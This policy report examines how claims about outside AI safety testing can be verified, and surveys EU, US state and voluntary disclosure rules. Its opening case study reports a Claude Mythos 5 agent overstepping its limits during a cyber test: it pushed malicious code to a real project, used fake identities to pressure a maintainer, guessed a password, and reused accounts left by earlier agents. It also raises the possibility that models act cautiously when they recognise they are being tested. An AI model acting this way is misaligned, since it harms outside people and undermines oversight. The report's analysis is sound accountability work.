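Readers can more easily verify what happened in a test when the tester and the developer each publish an account of the same events. Both did so after the July 2026 cyber evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes how the institute ran seven models 122 times in total on two simulated networks and asked them to find a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a second report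 from the institute were both published on 23 October.

The headline figures are consistent, but they cover different sets of models. UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across all models, or about 8%. Anthropic reported nine of 43 for Mythos 5 alone, or about 21%. UK AISI's count includes one more run because it also covers GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
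|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The institute pointed out that most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they weren't 19 separate incidents. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

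The matching figures from the two organisations confirm which model was tested, how it was configured and how often it misbehaved. They are weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be, because both organisations were describing the same runs.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on one point. In August the institute wrote that no agent had tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's systems. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of the other eight runs. Both statements could be true if the agent had been given that computer to work on, but someone who read only the August report wouldn't have expected the password guessing.

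Each organisation had an interest in how people explained the incident, since the institute would look careless if they blamed the test environment and Anthropic would if they blamed the model. Both accepted part of the responsibility. The institute wrote that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had also misconfigured some tasks so that the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve them within the rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and others to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Admissions like these are fairly strong evidence, because neither organisation had an obvious reason to make them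 up.

The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked a forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with those instructions. But the institute had already noted in August that the agent broke the rules in some runs even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Using different methods, Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models were much less aggressive. In October they disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, but the institute couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

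Both explanations could be true, and the drop in bad behaviour doesn't favour either, since either would account for it. Anthropic's explanation is the more convenient one for Anthropic, which sells the newer models. If Anthropic had published the only account, readers would have had the same figures but might not have seen the institute's doubt about them.

Both organisations also planned for METR to review the incident. Preparing for METR's scrutiny had already changed what Anthropic disclosed about earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by another evaluation partner. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity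 incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

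## Rules and standards that would make the claims checkable

Until 2025, a developer that described its outside testing vaguely, or didn't mention it at all, broke no law. The Seoul commitments called for an explanation, but no court or regulator could enforce them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since adopted rules that relate to outside testing, and groups of evaluators have written voluntary standards. The rules differ most in who can read what developers disclose. A European regulator is supposed to receive a detailed account, while the public gets at most a summary. California requires developers to inform the public directly but doesn't require much detail.

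### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can decline to sign the code and show that it complies by other means. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

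Appendix 3.5 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. The code specifies four systemic risks: weapons such as pathogens and chemical agents, loss of human control, large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation. The requirement appears to apply to each risk, so a government institute's test of hacking alone wouldn't satisfy it.

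A company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, which means, among other things, that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so a company might quite often be able to claim that it found nobody. But it would have to justify the claim to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

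Under Appendix 3.4 of the code, evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and computing power, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity and a helpful-only version. The code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither period is automatically a breach, because the time needed depends on the risk and the method, and another evaluator may have had longer. But a company would struggle to justify short periods on these grounds for every outside test of its most advanced model.

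The code's key terms are fairly open to interpretation. "Appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues devised their three access levels partly to make the term more precise. An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but the code doesn't specify how much paid work would amount to dependence.

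Some of those consulted on the draft thought it demanded too much. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the draft's expectations on time, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond the developing practice of giving selected assessors access under strict conditions. The submission describes the practice accurately, but that is a weak argument against a rule meant to improve it. The final text also addresses part of the concern by requiring evaluators to have security procedures and agree to protect confidential information.

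A signatory describes its outside tests in a Model Report, which it must submit to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. The report includes all results relevant to understanding the risks and any available reports by the evaluators, and it explains whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed. The Office also gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more.

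The company must also describe the access and resources outside evaluators had, or arrange for the evaluators to report this directly to the AI Office. The second option is better for checking a claim because it gives officials an account the developer didn't write.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks its obligations or supplies misleading information in reply to a formal request. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

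The public sees far less. Signatories publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to mention outside evaluators. If the code had applied when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, officials in Brussels might have known within weeks that UK AISI hadn't received the model before release, but the public might still have found out only after TIME asked.

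### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when such a company deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can publish these summaries in a system card. The full text of the law is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

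The statute doesn't define "extent". A developer might comply by writing that external evaluators tested several versions of the model, which would give a checker no name, date or scope to follow up. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the law, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), adds "if any" when it mentions the evaluators, so a company that used none could presumably comply by saying so. The duty also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can therefore leave out outside testing for other risks, such as how its model talks to suicidal teenagers.

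SB 53 is much clearer about what counts as release. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An "experimental" model that anyone can try is therefore deployed on the first day. If the law had been in force, Google could not have postponed the summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro until the production launch. A limited release counts too. The selected cybersecurity defenders who received Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 were third parties, so its summary was due by that day unless Google gave them the model mainly for evaluation. Google's list of model cards doesn't show whether the company met that deadline.

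New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York and California require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's phrase about third-party evaluators word for word. New York also adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

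The table compares what the EU code and the two state laws require a developer to disclose about each part of a testing claim.

| Part of the claim | EU code: to the AI Office | EU code: to the public | California and New York: to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | An explanation of the choice of evaluator | Nothing specific | The "extent" of third parties' involvement |
| Version | The versions on the market, with scores compared across versions | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
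| Date | No test dates, though the risk assessment must come before the market launch | Nothing specific | The model's release date |
| Duration | The time evaluators had, as part of their resources | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Access | A description | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Risks | Every systemic risk identified | A high-level description | A summary of the developer's own assessments |
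| Result | All relevant results, with samples | A high-level description | A summary of the developer's own results |
| Effect on release | Whether and how evaluators' input informed the decision | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Both states also make large developers publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and penalise them for not following it. If a company promised in its framework to have an outsider test every new flagship model before release, skipping a test would be a violation. But neither state requires this promise, so a cautious company would probably say only that it uses outside testers "where appropriate".

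### Whether a misleading claim would be illegal

California and New York both forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, so a literally true statement can break the law if it is materially misleading. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

Google's August 2025 statement that UK AISI had checked its models "as part of our development process" is a useful test case, although it came before either law took effect. If Google made the statement today, California's attorney general would have to show that it concerned the management of catastrophic risk. It probably would, given what the institute tests for. It is less certain that the statement was materially misleading, because Google gave TIME the correct order of events the same day. Google would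 also argue that it acted in good faith, and a court might well agree. It would be much easier to sue a developer that named an institute that had never received its model.

The attorney general would first have to find out that a claim was misleading. No official in California routinely compares system cards with testers' records. SB 53 protects employees who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a violation, and these employees are probably the most likely source of evidence. Because the protection is written for employees, it may not help an outside tester whose contract with the developer forbids disclosure.

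In California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens can't sue there either. A large developer would probably care more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the fine.

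No enforcement action over a testing claim had been widely reported in California by early December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that the office was building an AI accountability programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. However, the investigation Bonta described concerned sexually explicit images made with xAI's Grok. Employees may have complained about testing claims without the public knowing. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised report on employees' disclosures.

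SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a developer's agreement with CAISI or another agency required it to keep a test secret, the developer could argue that it could leave the test out of its summary. Outsiders would have trouble judging this argument, because they can't read the federal testing framework and may not be able to read the agreement.

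### Independent audits

Some states have gone further and want an outsider to check the developer's work regularly. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits of safety practices at companies developing the most advanced models. Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reported this requirement before the bill became law. California followed in September with laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

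New York dropped a third-party audit requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A bill introduced on 29 July 2026, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), would bring the idea back in a form well suited to checking developers' claims. Each year, a large developer would have to hire a third party to report, among other things, whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the third party's findings. The third party would see unredacted documents and judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful.

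If the bill passed, a verifier with access to the private record would have to compare it with the developer's public account of its testing. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and officials could inspect the full version. The bill has some weaknesses. The developer would choose and pay the verifier, although the payment couldn't depend on the result, and the state would not have to accredit verifiers until 2029. A yearly report might also come many months after a misleading claim, when people no longer used the model. The Assembly sent the bill to its science and technology committee.

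In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026), the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Financial auditors work to detailed standards, and in the United States a board oversees those who audit public companies and can punish them. AI auditors don't yet have such standards or such a board. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body to supervise them, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

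### Voluntary standards

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

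The proposal treats Level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all advanced AI. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies and requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. The levels would help with cases like METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which partly depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. A reader who saw only the level would know that the evaluation relied to some extent on the company's statements, but not which answers the auditor had accepted without verifying them.

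The same work recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they stay valid, and that they lapse automatically when those conditions fail. The claim "METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol" would have needed such a condition when OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a different model under the same name.

AEF-1, a standard from Stosz and colleagues (2025), sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. Evaluators could cite the standard when a developer offered too little access. Charnock and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when an evaluator needs each kind of access. Two evaluators could therefore have quite different access and both claim to meet AEF-1.

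In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for system cards that starts with tests of chemical and biological risk. It lists the details a developer should report so that outside readers can judge how rigorous a test was, and it includes a template. STREAM would help more with clarifying what a test measured and what the result was than with establishing that an outsider ran it.

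In July 2026 the government institutes published their own guidance, *Best Practice*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It comes from ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators record the model's version, which provider served it, all relevant settings, and whether its safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs and, if a model remarks that it is being tested, report this with the results.

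These are mostly the details that a checker needs, but the guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, such as sets of questions with computer-graded answers. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents or studies of whether a model helps people do harm, which make up most of the government testing that developers describe in their cards. The guidance is also mainly about keeping good records, so an institute could follow all of it without ever telling the public that a test took place.

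No one enforces these standards or penalizes developers for breaking them, but a developer that falsely claimed to follow one might violate California's rule on misleading statements.

### Proposals for the federal government

Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary federal testing framework, which is still unpublished. Under the order, officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking for the government to ask for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes.

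The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the framework's trusted partners.

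This would probably improve the government's judgements, but it would do little to help an outsider check a system card. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, and much of their work would stay classified. Published criteria for trusted partners would help more directly by showing what kinds of organisations could get a model before the public did, and so what a developer might mean by a test "before release".

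Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, calling for legislation that would require outside testing at the leading laboratories and place evaluators inside them. Evaluators who worked inside a laboratory all year wouldn't have to fit their tests into the week before a launch. They could also see which version the company released, and might notice risks from internal use that a pre-release test comes too late to prevent.

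Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months would depend heavily on the company for access to buildings, systems and colleagues, and may find it harder to criticise the people they work with. They would also see more secrets, as METR did in its work on Anthropic's research, and might be able to publish a smaller share of what they learned. The benefit to outsiders would depend on whether the evaluators could say what they had tested without needing the company's permission to do so.

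### A dated statement by the tester

A more modest remedy would be for the tester to publish a few sentences about every test soon after the model's release. An invented example might read:

> We had access to Model X, checkpoint 4, from 2 to 13 March 2026 and ran tests on seven working days. We could read the model's reasoning, and the developer had switched off the filters. We tested only hacking ability. The developer checked this statement for confidential material and changed nothing. We have not certified the model as safe.

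The statement covers six of the eight parts of a claim and leaves out the result and its effect on the release. Results take longest to write up and contain the most sensitive material, so requiring them would give everyone a reason to delay.

Such a statement would have resolved several disputes from the past two years. People would have known in the spring of 2025 whether UK AISI had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch. METR's dates for o3 would have shown whether OpenAI's figure of 15 days referred to working days. xAI's unnamed tester of Grok 4 would have had to identify itself.

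If an institute published these statements routinely, the absence of one would also suggest that it hadn't tested the model, and it wouldn't have to announce that it had been left out. For Claude Mythos 5.1, eight weeks without a report would have lowered the estimated probability of a test only from 90% to 64%. If the institute published within a week of release after 98% of its tests, a week without a report would lower the probability from 90% to about 15% (0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.1) ≈ 0.15).

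Criminals can try the released model themselves, so they don't need hints from the statement. This weakens the most obvious objection, which is that revealing what the institute hadn't tested for, such as biological risks, would harm security.

The objection is stronger for classified testing. A model enters the American framework only if its hacking abilities exceed a secret threshold, so confirming that it went through the framework would reveal that it exceeded the threshold. Once the model is public, a foreign government can measure those abilities itself, so secrecy achieves little. If only selected partners can use the model, it is reasonable for the tester to wait before disclosing the test. The developer should then wait too, because a test that is too secret for the tester to mention is also too secret to advertise.

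Writing the statement would take little work. Evaluators who follow the international network's guidance already record the version and settings, and they know when they had the model. CAISI had completed roughly 40 evaluations by May 2026. Even if each statement took a full working day, one person could write all 40 in about two months. Approval could take longer. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to clear METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a similar process could delay a five-sentence statement for weeks. The simplest solution is for the evaluator and developer to agree on the wording when the developer grants access, leaving only the dates and version to be filled in later.

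The more serious drawback is that a developer might refuse to work with a tester who would publish the length of a very short test. Anthropic seems unlikely to refuse, because it has disclosed very short tests in its own system cards. The companies that say the least about outside testing have the strongest reason to object, so a purely voluntary scheme would tend to produce statements about developers whose claims are already fairly easy to check.

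Political pressure is harder to deal with, because the British and American institutes are both part of government departments. A minister who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington or a large investor could hold back a statement, or have officials shorten it to "we work closely with the company". A fixed format would make this easier to notice, because a missing date would stand out. It wouldn't stop a government from abandoning the practice or quietly deciding not to test a model.

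Governments might also use the statements to advertise their own work, and developers might use them as endorsements. The final sentence of the example is meant to discourage this. Some companies would no doubt leave that sentence out when quoting the statement, but readers could compare the quotation with the original.

Legislators could require disclosure from developers who wouldn't volunteer it. California and New York could replace the phrase "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" with a list of required details, and forbid contracts that stop a tester from confirming them. In Europe, companies can choose to have their evaluators report their access and resources directly to the AI Office. Evaluators who do this already have to write down most of these details, and could publish a short version if their contracts let them.
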